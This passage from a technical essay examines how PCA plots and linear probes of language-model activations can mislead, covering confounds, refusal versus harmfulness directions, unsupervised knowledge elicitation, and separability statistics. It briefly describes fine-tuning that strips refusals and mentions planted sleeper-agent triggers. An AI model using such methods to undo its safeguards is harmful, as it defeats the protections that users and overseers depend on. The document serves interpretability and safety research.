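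Teo and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's activations and found harmful and benign prompts mixed together. Yet the model refused 92% of the harmful prompts in their evaluation and none of the benign ones, so it must distinguish them. They remark that the plot seems to contradict their theory that such models represent safety linearly. When they added the third component, a plane separated the two kinds of prompts, which means that a hyperplane also separates them in the full activation space.

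Teo and colleagues designed two modified versions of Gemma to weaken its linear representation of safety. In one, a matrix reduces the dimension of the vectors that one attention head per layer uses to compare tokens. The other passes the activations through a narrower layer early in the network, with 1,536 dimensions. After they fine-tuned both versions, harmful and benign prompts remained mixed in three components, and they drew the stronger conclusion that these models "do not represent safety as a linear concept".

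Three components can't establish this. In the original model, the classes were mixed in two components but separable in three, so classes that are mixed in three may be separable in more. Even the narrow layer in the second version has 1,536 dimensions, and the plot has only three. Teo and colleagues added a third component for the original model because the two-component plot contradicted their hypothesis, but they stopped at three for the modified models because that plot agreed with it.

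Teo and colleagues also trained linear probes on the full activations, which test the claim much more directly. On held-out prompts, the probes were less accurate for both modified versions of Gemma than for the original. The same was true for Llama2-7B-Chat, but the reduction was slight for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. In discussing the probes, the researchers conclude only that the modified models represent safety "more weakly" in linear form, which the results support. Probe accuracy would have to fall to chance to show that harmfulness is not linearly decodable at all.

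The behaviour of the modified models also makes a complete loss unlikely. The version with the reduced attention vectors refused every harmful prompt and 25% of the benign ones. If both kinds were equally common, guessing "harmful" whenever the model refused and "benign" otherwise would be right 87.5% of the time. A language model scores each possible next token using a weighted sum of its final activation, so its choice between any two tokens depends on which side of a hyperplane that activation lies on. If refusals tend to start with the same words, a linear rule on the last layer should identify many of the refused prompts.

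Teo and colleagues make a similar inference about emotion in the main part of the same paper. Prompts that describe positive and negative events form separate clusters in the last layer of models with more than 3,000 dimensions, but overlap in smaller models. They take the overlap to suggest that the smaller models lack a linear representation of emotion. Here too, probes trained on the full activations were less accurate for models with fewer than 2,000 dimensions. Both the plots and the probes therefore suggest that larger models represent emotion more clearly, but the probes show a difference in degree rather than the lack of a linear representation in smaller models.

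### Concept directions in 17 language models

A larger study, *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026), appears at first to show that concepts are routinely missing from the leading components of language models' activations. The study computed directions for 27 concepts in 17 models. Each concept comes from pairs of words, such as a country and its capital, a male and a female word, or two forms of a verb. To find each direction, the researchers ran the words through the model one at a time, took the final-layer activations and averaged the differences within the pairs.

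Acharya and colleagues then measured how each concept direction relates to a set of axes ordered by variance. They computed these axes from the model's unembedding matrix, not from activations. This matrix has one row per token and converts the final activation into scores for the next token. The first axis is the direction along which these rows vary most (strictly, the one with the largest mean square, since the rows are not centred). Activations may vary most along different axes, so the study doesn't directly show what a PCA plot would miss. They acknowledge that axes computed from activations might give a different picture.

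The main measure is a kind of Gini value, the signed area between a curve and the diagonal. The curve goes through the axes in order and plots the fraction of the concept direction's squared length covered so far against the fraction of the variance covered so far. The value is negative if the direction lies mostly along axes with little variance. All 17 models have negative values, with a mean of −0.282.

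A negative value is less remarkable than it may seem, because random directions also have one. A random direction spreads its squared length about evenly over the axes, while the first axes hold more than an even share of the variance. In the model with the least concentrated variance, the first 10% of the axes hold 27% of the variance but only about 10% of a random direction's squared length. For nine Qwen models, Acharya and colleagues report values between −0.161 and −0.207 for random directions. The values for concept directions are more negative in all nine models, by 0.046 to 0.210.

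Their second measure includes this comparison for every model. It is the fraction of the variance explained by the leading components needed to capture half of a direction's squared length. A higher fraction means that the direction lies further down the list of components.

| Model | Halfway point for concepts | Halfway point for random directions | Gap | Gini value for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
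| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.000 | 0.735 | +0.265 | −0.436 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.973 | 0.735 | +0.238 | −0.272 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.927 | 0.849 | +0.078 | −0.364 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.771 | 0.771 | +0.001 | −0.159 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.738 | 0.748 | −0.010 | −0.140 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.620 | 0.736 | −0.116 | −0.076 |
| Mean of all 17 | 0.926 | 0.758 | +0.169 | −0.282 |

Llama-3.2-3B has almost no gap, and the gap is negative in Llama-3.2-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B. The Gini values of these three models are also closer to zero than any of the random values for the Qwen models. The tendency is strong in most of the other models, but it is not a general property of transformers.

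The way the directions are computed could also produce this result. The activations for the two words in a pair may share a large component along the high-variance axes, and subtracting one from the other removes it. Acharya and colleagues therefore tried two methods without subtraction. In the first, they picked the directions learned by sparse autoencoders that responded most differently to the two words in each pair. With the top five directions per concept, the mean Gini values were −0.240 for Gemma-2-2b, −0.276 for Gemma-2-9b and −0.193 for Llama-3.1-8B.

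The other method used the weights of linear probes. The probes for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B had a mean accuracy above 99%, and their weights had mean Gini values of −0.167 and −0.185, respectively. For Gemma-2-9b, the probes failed on 25 of the 27 concepts, with an accuracy of 50%, and the researchers excluded that model from their claims about probes. The sparse autoencoders give better support than the probes. The value for Qwen2.5-3B is close to the −0.175 for random directions in the same model, so its probe weights lie only slightly further down the axes than chance would put them.

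Acharya and colleagues warn that visualisations based on the top principal components may miss concepts. This is plausible even if concept directions have no tendency to lie outside those components. If a difference of means pointed in a random direction in 2,048 dimensions, any two components would contain on average about 0.1% of its squared length, so the class means would be only about 3% as far apart in the plot as in the full space. A concept is visible only if its direction aligns with the leading components much better than a random direction would.

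The same study shows more directly that information can be spread across many axes. Acharya and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from either the first 10% or the last 10% of the axes. Across eight models, accuracy was 55% to 64% with the first 10% and 51% to 63% with the last 10%, and the first 10% did better in six of the models. With all dimensions, accuracy was 78% to 86%, so neither group contained all the linearly decodable information.

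### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

A few leading components sometimes preserve nearly all of a model's behavior on familiar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether this also holds on unfamiliar ones. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

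The second attention layer compares vectors called queries and keys, which it computes from the activations. Friedman and colleagues collected these vectors for 1,000 training strings and applied singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA. They then replaced each query and key with its projection onto the leading directions and ran the rest of the model as before.

With only four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On patterns that had not, the original model remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it. They also often differed on strings nested more than 10 levels deep, where the original model was right about 75% of the time. A version with eight directions did poorly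 at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

The leading directions captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. This is often enough to find the right bracket in familiar strings, but unfamiliar ones require finer distinctions. Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading directions might lack these, and both also apply to PCA plots. The directions come from training strings, so they may leave out differences that matter only for other inputs. Alternatively, the finer features may be present in the training strings but have little variance, like the hard feature in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues.

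The results were similar for larger models trained to predict the next character in Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and compared the predictions with those of the original model. Agreement was higher for Java than for JavaScript, PHP and Go, but it did not clearly drop for Java code nested more deeply than the training code. Simplifying a head that helps copy names from earlier in the code had the largest effect. When the researchers kept 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the other languages.

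Friedman and colleagues also changed the second attention layer of the bracket model to read only from the position with the highest score, instead of a weighted mixture of positions. This change doesn't depend on any sample of data. The simplified model matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Simplifying a model can therefore lead to overestimates, as well as underestimates, of how well the original will generalise.

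### How often the leading components contain what matters

One could argue that these failures are exceptions, and that networks usually use the features with the largest variance. Kitouni and colleagues found good evidence for this in nuclear physics networks, which kept most of their accuracy with only the first few components. They tested several layers and measured the error in predicted binding energy, the energy needed to take a nucleus apart. They also cite work that removes low-variance components from language models with little loss.

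The helix visible in the plot of the leading components corresponds to something the network uses. Kitouni and colleagues fitted a mathematical helix to the points and varied its shape to see how the predictions changed. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predictions by a constant amount, much like the term for a nucleus's volume in a standard physics formula. Increasing its radius sharpened the downward curves in the predictions, which they link to a term for the imbalance between protons and neutrons.

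The bracket experiments support the same reply for familiar inputs, where four directions were enough. Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets also support it, because removing the top components left almost no linear information about truth.

But the inference from a mixed plot assumes that every feature that matters has large variance, and evidence that large-variance features matter doesn't show this. In the network by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy feature has large variance and controls an output, but the hard feature also matters and doesn't have large variance. Overall performance can hide the loss of such a feature. With two components, the network's accuracy is 100% on the easy feature and 50% on the hard one, for an average of 75%. The network has kept half of its improvement over chance, although it has lost one of its two abilities entirely.

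An error score for binding energy has a similar weakness. Binding energy grows roughly in proportion to the total number of protons and neutrons, so components that capture this trend can remove most of the error. Dropping the remaining components could then erase a smaller effect and barely change the score. Kitouni and colleagues need a "relatively small number" of components, which may be more than two, so their result doesn't show that a two-component plot would be enough.

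The reply is therefore strongest when the label is the main thing the model computes and the inputs differ in little else. It is much weaker for one of many features in a language model, where other features may dominate the same two components. It is not yet known how often a decodable label is missing from those components. The cleanest demonstrations use small artificial tasks, and the Gemma-1.1-7B-IT result is a single case. A useful estimate would require comparing a probe on two components with a probe on the full activations, for many labels and in several language models.

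## When a clear separation in the plot misleads

Classes that are linearly separable in a PCA plot are also linearly separable in the full activation space, but the separation may reflect a property other than the one named in the legend, and the model may not use it. Some classes also look separated in a plot although no line divides them, and some plots look clear only because a researcher picked the best of several hundred.

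### Confounds

Suppose a researcher collects harmful requests that all end in a question mark and harmless ones that all end in a full stop, then records the activation at the final token. The class means are 12 units apart on an axis for punctuation and 2 units apart on an axis for harmfulness. Within each class, activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

PC1 points along the difference of means, (12, 2). Punctuation accounts for 144/148 = 97% of the squared length of this vector. The plot shows two clouds about 12 standard deviations apart, and a linear probe would make almost no errors, even on held-out requests, because those follow the same punctuation pattern. The label "harmful" is therefore linearly decodable in this dataset, but the probe mostly detects question marks.

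The rule fails when a harmful request ends in a full stop. Measured from the midpoint between the class means, such requests lie around (−6, 1). Their average score is 12 × (−6) + 2 × 1 = −70, almost six standard deviations on the harmless side of the boundary. If half of each class ended in a question mark, the rule would be right 50% of the time, compared with 84% for a rule based on the harmfulness axis alone.

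When the plot is redrawn with balanced punctuation, PC1 is the punctuation axis, with a variance of 37. Both classes have the same distribution along it, so the two clouds remain, but each now contains both colours. The harmfulness axis has a variance of 2 and becomes PC2, and the colours partly separate along it.

Topic, length and template can have the same effect. They are especially likely to differ when the two classes come from different datasets, such as harmful requests from a safety benchmark and harmless ones from a general instruction dataset. Matching the classes helps, but researchers can only match on differences they have thought of. Marks and Tegmark matched their classes carefully, and their truth axes still did not line up across datasets.

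### Harmfulness or refusal

Some confounds are hard to remove because they follow from the label. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a separation between the two could reflect either the harm in the request or the fact that the model is about to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at harmful prompts that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options" for profit.

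The experiments used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. Each model's chat template adds fixed tokens after the user's instruction. Without these tokens, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. This suggested that the models form part of their refusal at the added tokens, after processing the whole instruction.

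Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the template. At each position, they computed one mean activation for the refused harmful prompts and another for the accepted harmless prompts. They then used cosine similarity to see which mean the exceptions were closer to on average.

| Position | Accepted harmful prompts are closer to | Refused harmless prompts are closer to | Grouping follows |
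|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the instruction | refused harmful | accepted harmless | harmfulness |
| Last token of the template | accepted harmless | refused harmful | refusal |

A PCA plot of only refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless prompts could separate the colours at both positions. But it couldn't show whether harmfulness or refusal separated them, because the two always occur together in these prompts.

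Zhao and colleagues list Zheng and colleagues among those who assumed that the grouping at the last token reflects harmfulness. If a model refuses nearly every harmful question, the grouping could reflect refusal instead. This is less of a concern for Zheng and colleagues' orca-2 plot, because orca-2 answered many of the harmful questions at least occasionally.

The evidence from the exceptions is also limited. The similarities are averages, so individual prompts can fall on the other side. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appears only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues looked for accepted harmful prompts separately at each position and needed another benchmark to find enough of them, so differences between the prompts may contribute to the result. They call their result an existence proof and do not claim it holds for larger models.

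### The most prominent feature

When the points in a PCA plot are coloured by label, researchers can see if the clusters do not match the classes. They lose this check when they use PC1 as the classifier, as in some attempts to find out what a model knows without using labels.

One such method uses pairs of texts that contain the same question, once with a positive answer and once with a negative one. It centres the activations for the positive and negative texts separately, subtracts one activation in each pair from the other, and runs PCA on the differences. It classifies each question by the sign of its PC1 score. If truth is the largest source of variation in these differences, PC1 separates the questions by their correct answer.

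Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested this method on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. With ordinary prompts, the method predicted well whether a review was positive. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and PC1 predicted the random word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character, Alice, thought of the review, and the method predicted her opinion.

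The activations still contained information about the reviews. In plots of the first three components, they formed groups by random word or by Alice's opinion, with subgroups by the sentiment of the review. Someone who coloured those plots only by Alice's opinion would see a clean separation and could miss the sentiment subgroups.

It may seem odd that the random word affects PC1 at all, since both texts in a pair end with the same word and the subtraction should cancel it. The subtraction does cancel any effect that is the same in both texts. But suppose the activation also contains a term that depends on the word and the answer together. Let *s* be 1 for the positive answer and −1 for the negative one, let *b* be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let *r* be 1 for a good review and −1 for a bad one. If the activation has the value *csb* on one axis and *tsr* on another, the difference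 within a pair is

(2*cb*, 2*tr*).

The second term represents truth, because *sr* is 1 when the answer matches the review. With equally common words and reviews, the variances are 4*c*² and 4*t*², so PC1 corresponds to whichever of *c* and *t* is larger. If *c* = 3 and *t* = 1, PC1 always identifies the word but identifies the sentiment no better than chance, while PC2 always identifies the sentiment.

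Farquhar and colleagues tested a second method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which was meant to avoid this problem by looking for something specific to knowledge. It trains a probe to assign each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the positive answer and *p*⁻ for the negative one. For each pair it minimises

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. But both terms are zero for any yes/no property *h* of the question, with values 1 and 0, if *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. By this criterion, a probe that detects "Banana" is as good as one that detects truth. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. In the experiments, though, many CCS probes did learn to detect the random word, and CCS agreed with PCA more often than their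 accuracies alone would predict.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that researchers could list all the features that behave like knowledge and pick out the right one. There may be many such features, because representing the beliefs of many different people and groups can help a model predict internet text. They also note that the direction in their own example might track only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match, rather than Alice's opinion.

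The distractor didn't always determine the predictions. In another experiment, Alice gave wrong answers only about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her answers, but PCA mostly predicted the correct topic. The plot of three components still showed four clusters, divided by topic and by whether the text was about a company.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B and less artificial distractors. They gave the model pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and changed one solution in each pair, chosen at random. When a character in the prompt agreed with that solution, most of the methods they tested, including ones that do not use PCA, lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within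 5 points when the solution had extra punctuation, and within 2 when it was in a different tense.

On a set of fact-checked political statements, nearly all the methods followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness. The exceptions were methods that combined the first 128 or 256 principal components, which is consistent with correctness being present but not the most prominent feature. Combining components did not reliably help on other data. A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), also attributes poor results in distinguishing safe computer commands from malicious ones to features such as answer length.

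Canavan and colleagues explain these results by salience, but they infer salience from which feature the methods find, so salience can't predict which feature the methods will find. Researchers can also make a feature salient themselves, as Anthropic did when it planted the trigger in its sleeper agents.

### Groups that no line separates

People can see groups of many shapes in a scatter plot, but a linear rule can only divide the plot along a straight line. Suppose class A fills a disc of radius 1 and class B lies on a ring of radius 3 around the same centre. The classes look distinct, but no straight line can put all of A on one side and all of B on the other. The centre of A is the midpoint between any two opposite points of B, and if two points lie on the same side of a line, so does their midpoint.

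The best line cuts off a piece of the ring and classifies about 70% of the points correctly if the classes are equally common. The AUROC is 0.5 along every direction, because both classes are symmetric about the centre. The squared distance from the centre is at most 1 for class A and exactly 9 for class B, so any threshold between 1 and 9 gives a curved boundary that separates them.

A small text classifier from a 2026 interpretability puzzle has a feature like this. The network detects eight properties of short texts, such as whether they mention food or a country. In a layer with 64 dimensions, linear probes reach AUROCs of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties. For country mentions, the linear probe scores 0.49, while a small neural network trained on the same activations scores 0.99. In the PCA plot, texts that mention a country cluster around the centre and the others lie further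 out.

The network represents whether a text mentions a country mostly along the axis it also uses for food. Texts on one side of zero mention food and texts on the other side don't, while texts close to zero on either side mention a country. The squared distance from zero along this axis predicts the country label with an AUROC of 0.98. The pattern in the plot correctly shows that the network distinguishes texts that mention a country from those that don't, but it would be wrong to conclude that a linear rule can separate them.

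An XOR pattern is another example. Suppose there are four tight clusters, with class A at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and class B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). All four clusters are easy to see, but no line separates the classes, because the two clusters in each class have their midpoint at (0, 0). A line can reach at most 75% accuracy, by cutting off one corner.

A third coordinate can make the same points linearly separable. If the activation also contains the product of the two plotted coordinates, which is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, a plane separates the classes. The plot looks the same whether or not the activation contains this product.

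Language models do seem to contain such products. Samuel Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, doubted that the result with "Banana" and "Shed" was possible, because it required the model to store an arbitrary combination of two features. He ran experiments to refute this idea, but they supported it, as he reports in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024). He put "Alice:" in front of half of the city statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The XOR label is true if a statement starts with "Alice:" or contains "not", but doesn't do both.

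Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations predicted this XOR label with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The presence of "not" appeared along PC1 and the name along PC3, but the XOR label became visible only from about PC6. A plot of PC1 against PC3 coloured by the XOR label should therefore show the four-corner pattern, even though the activations contain a linear rule for the label along other directions.

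### Choosing among many plots

Picking the clearest of many plots, such as the 960 counted earlier, can produce a separation by chance. Suppose the two classes do not differ at all and each has *n* points, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The class means in a plot will still be some distance apart. Along each axis, the difference between them has variance 2/*n*, and if the points are normally distributed, the distance exceeds *g* with probability

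exp(−*ng*²/4).

Among *m* independent plots, the largest distance has a median of about 2√(ln(1.44*m*)/*n*). The table gives this typical distance in within-class standard deviations:

| Points per class | One plot | Clearest of 50 | Clearest of 960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With ten points per class, the class means are 1.7 standard deviations apart in the clearest of 960 plots, and a line halfway between them would classify about 80% of the points correctly. With 1,000 points per class, the classes look mixed even in the clearest plot. The distance between the means is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of plots, *m*, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points per class, *n*. Increasing the number of plots from 50 to 960 therefore increases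 the distance by about 30%, while reducing the points per class from 100 to ten more than triples it.

Real plots are not independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. The effective number of choices is therefore smaller than the number of plots, but judging by the table, this reduces chance separations less than having more points does. Researchers may also try several labels or versions of a dataset before settling on one, and these attempts add to *m*. Chance separations become far more common in higher dimensions.

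Choosing which plot to show can mislead readers even when the pattern in it is real. Farquhar and colleagues ran the TruthfulQA questions through Chinchilla with three instructions. The plot for the plainest instruction showed no clusters of true and false answers. Clusters were somewhat visible when the prompt asked the model to interpret questions literally, with or without attributing the answers to a professor. The PCA classifier also became more accurate, so the clusters are unlikely to be due to chance. But a reader who saw only the professor plot would not know that the separation depended on the prompt's wording.

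Canavan and colleagues faced a similar choice and probed the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems, which may have inflated the scores on those problems. This could explain some loss of accuracy on any modified version. It can't easily explain the loss of over 10 points when a character agreed with a solution, because accuracy at the same layer changed by only about 2 points when the tense differed.

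### Information the model may not use

Even a separation that is real, linear and free of confounds shows only that the information is present at one layer and position, and later layers may not use it. For example, a linear probe could read from the activations whether a statement has exactly one of "Alice:" and "not" (the XOR of the two), though Marks could see no use for this information. The XOR may be a by-product of other computations that the model needs.

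In an example that matters more in practice, Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, after which the models also accepted harmful requests they had not seen in training. But at the last token of the instruction, the similarity scores that marked these requests as harmful hardly changed. The activations still contained the information that the requests were harmful, but it no longer led the models to refuse.

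Adding a difference of means to the activations, as Marks and Tegmark did for truth, tests whether a direction affects behaviour. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Both directions can therefore cause refusals, but we can't tell from this whether the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request or just triggers the words of a refusal.

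Zhao and colleagues designed a second test in which the two explanations predict different answers. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model pushed towards refusal should keep answering "No" to harmless instructions, while a model that represents them as harmful should switch to "Certainly". In Qwen2, adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", and adding the harmfulness direction often changed it to "Certainly". The other models gave similar results. These results are much better evidence for two separate representations than the clusters alone.

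Adding a direction to the activations shows that the model can respond to it, but not that the model relies on it for ordinary inputs. A large enough change may push activations into regions that no normal prompt reaches, so researchers also remove directions. If *v* has length 1, replacing each activation *x* with *x* − (*x*·*v*)*v* erases all variation along *v*, and a behaviour that depends on *v* should then weaken or disappear.

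In the question mark example, removing PC1 would erase most of the information about punctuation but keep 97% of the squared distance between harmful and harmless requests with the same punctuation. A model that bases its refusals on harmfulness would still refuse harmful requests, which would suggest that it did not rely on PC1, even though PC1 produced the clear separation in the plot. However, behaviour can also survive the removal of a direction the model did use, because later layers can sometimes recover the lost information from other token positions.

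## Linear separability in high dimension and how to test for it

A linear probe trained on full activations can find a class difference that the first two components leave out. With thousands of dimensions, however, a probe can also separate classes that do not differ. How easily this happens depends on the number of points and dimensions.

### Counting separable labellings

Thomas Cover, an information theorist, worked out the exact relation in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition* (1965). Take *n* points in *d* dimensions and give each one of two labels, which can be done in 2ⁿ ways. Suppose the points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than *d* of them (in a plane, no three points lie on one line). The number of labellings that some hyperplane separates is then

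*L*(*n*, *d*) = 2 × [C(*n* − 1, 0) + C(*n* − 1, 1) + … + C(*n* − 1, *d*)],

where C(*n* − 1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n* − 1. The positions of the points don't matter beyond this condition.

The proof adds the points one at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first *n* points and add another point. If one of the separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, a slight shift puts the point on either side, so both labels are possible. Otherwise, only one label is. A hyperplane that has to pass through a given point has one degree of freedom less, and the labellings it can produce number *L*(*n*, *d* − 1). Therefore

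*L*(*n* + 1, *d*) = *L*(*n*, *d*) + *L*(*n*, *d* − 1),

and the formula follows from this rule. For three points in a plane it gives 8, which is every labelling. For four points it gives 14 of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are the XOR patterns, with each class on one diagonal.

Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the share of labellings that are separable. It equals the probability that *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most *d* heads:

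| Points | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 99 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 50% | 100% |

When there are fewer activations than dimensions, such as 200 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can generally separate them under any labelling, even a random one. Perfect separation of the data used to fit the hyperplane is therefore not evidence that the model represents the label.

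Exactly half of all labellings are separable when *n* = 2(*d* + 1), which is 8,194 points for 4,096 dimensions. The separable share drops abruptly around this number, from more than 99.999% at 7,800 points to less than 0.001% at 8,600. A rule that separates the training data, like those in *RAPTOR*, is therefore surprising only if there are well over twice as many points as dimensions.

Activations are not always in general position. In a LLaMA model, the embedding step gives every full stop the same vector, so at layer 0 all statements have the same activation at their final full stop. No hyperplane can separate these activations, even if there are only two. From the first layer on, attention brings in information from the rest of the statement, and the points move apart.

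In two dimensions, by contrast, the theorem implies that a line can separate only 39,802 of the 2²⁰⁰ possible labellings of 200 points. PCA chooses the plane without using the labels, so if the labels had nothing to do with the activations, the chance of a perfect separation in one plot would be practically zero. A perfect separation is therefore very unlikely to be luck, though it may still come from a confound.

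With ten points, luck could realistically explain a perfect separation, since a line can separate the two classes in 9% of all labellings. If each class must have five points, the share depends on how the points are arranged. It is 10 of 252, or 4%, for points at the corners of a regular decagon. Across 50 unrelated plots of ten randomly labelled points, a researcher would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one perfect separation.

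### When PCA has too few points

With few points, a PCA plot is also more likely to fail to show a real difference between classes. Even for round classes, where PC1 should point along the difference of means, sampling error can hide the difference completely.

Suppose two equally large classes have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and means Δ apart. The variance along the difference of means is then 1 + Δ²/4, and it is 1 in every perpendicular direction. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance model, because one variance stands out from the rest. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for nonnull complex sample covariance matrices*, found a threshold for such models. In the limit of many points and many dimensions, the top eigenvalue of the sample reflects the spike only if

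Δ²/4 > √(*d*/*n*).

With 200 points in 4,096 dimensions, the right-hand side is 4.5. If the means are 4 standard deviations apart, the left-hand side is 4, which is below the threshold. In the limit, the top component would be unrelated to the difference of means, even though the best linear rule classifies 98% of points correctly.

The dot products between the centred activations explain why, since PCA can compute the scores in a plot from them alone. With Δ = 4, the class difference adds 4 to the dot product of two points in the same class and subtracts 4 if their classes differ. Noise changes each dot product by a random amount with a standard deviation of √4,096 = 64. A single pair therefore gives almost no information about class, but the class pattern repeats over all pairs. Its strength in the matrix of dot products is *n*Δ²/4 = 800, which is below the √(*nd*) = 905 it must exceed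 to stand out from the noise.

A probe is fitted using the class labels, so it doesn't have to search all possible patterns for the one that separates the classes. A difference-of-means probe fitted on the same 200 points classifies about 79% of new points correctly.

Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, derived the angle between the estimated component and the true direction above the threshold, and later work covered cases with more dimensions than points. If we write *s* for Δ²/4 and γ for *d*/*n*, the distance between the class means along PC1 is

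2√((*s*² − γ)/(*s* + γ))

within-class standard deviations. For 200 points in 4,096 dimensions, this gives:

| True distance between means | Best possible accuracy | Difference-of-means probe on new points | Distance along PC1 | Accuracy along PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 68% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 89% | 1.7 | 80% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 95% | 2.9 | 92% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 99.6% | 5.1 | 99% |

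The zeros are limiting values. In a real sample of 200 points, the change around the threshold is gradual, so at a distance of 4, just below the threshold of 4.3, some plots would show the colours separating slightly.

The threshold distance, 2(*d*/*n*)^¼, falls slowly as the number of points grows. In 4,096 dimensions, it is 6.0 with 50 points, 4.3 with 200 and 2.8 with 1,000. Overlap between round classes in a PCA plot is therefore good evidence against a separating direction only if the sample is large. In real activations, the variance is concentrated in fewer directions, so PCA estimates the leading components more reliably, but this doesn't make them more relevant to the classes.

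### Accuracy against the number of components

The following test avoids both errors. It measures how well a linear rule predicts the label on new activations, and how much of that performance remains when the rule uses only the plotted components.

1. Divide the inputs into a training set and a test set before fitting anything. Keep inputs that share a question or a source text on the same side.
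2. Compute the mean, any scaling and the principal components on the training set only.
3. Train a linear probe on the first two components, then on more of them (for example 8, 32 and 128), and finally on the full activations.
4. Measure each probe's accuracy or AUROC on the test set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random labels, and test the original probes on new kinds of input.

Fitting PCA on the test set too can make the test points behave differently from new activations, even though PCA ignores the labels. If there are fewer points than dimensions, the components partly follow the noise in the points used to fit them. For example, if 200 points in 4,096 dimensions are pure noise with a variance of 1 in each dimension, their variance along the first component is about 30, while new points have a variance of 1 along the same direction.

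The curve of test scores distinguishes cases that look the same in a plot where the classes overlap. If the probe is at chance with two components and accurate with all of them, the label is decodable but not visible in the plot. If the probe is at chance throughout, the label may not be linearly decodable, or the training set may be too small. In the table above, the probe reaches only 68% for classes 3 standard deviations apart, where the best possible rule reaches 93%. With 2,000 training points, the probe would reach 86%. It is therefore worth checking whether accuracy still rises with more training data before concluding from a low score that the label is not linearly decodable.

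*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for different numbers of components. The researchers asked whether a model's activations distinguish the steps of its written reasoning, such as recalling a formula, doing arithmetic or stating the final answer. GPT-5 gave each passage one of eight labels, and its label matched the majority label from human annotators for 64 of 84 passages. For each label, the researchers used up to 300 passages for training and up to 60 for testing.

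They fitted PCA on the training passages and computed, for each label, the difference between the mean of its passages and the mean of all others. They then scored the test passages along this direction. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the eight labels and a range of middle layers. Each passage is represented by either its average activation over all tokens or the activation at its middle token.

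| Model | Activation | 8 components | 32 components | 128 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | average | 0.908 | 0.934 | 0.938 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | average | 0.886 | 0.909 | 0.914 |
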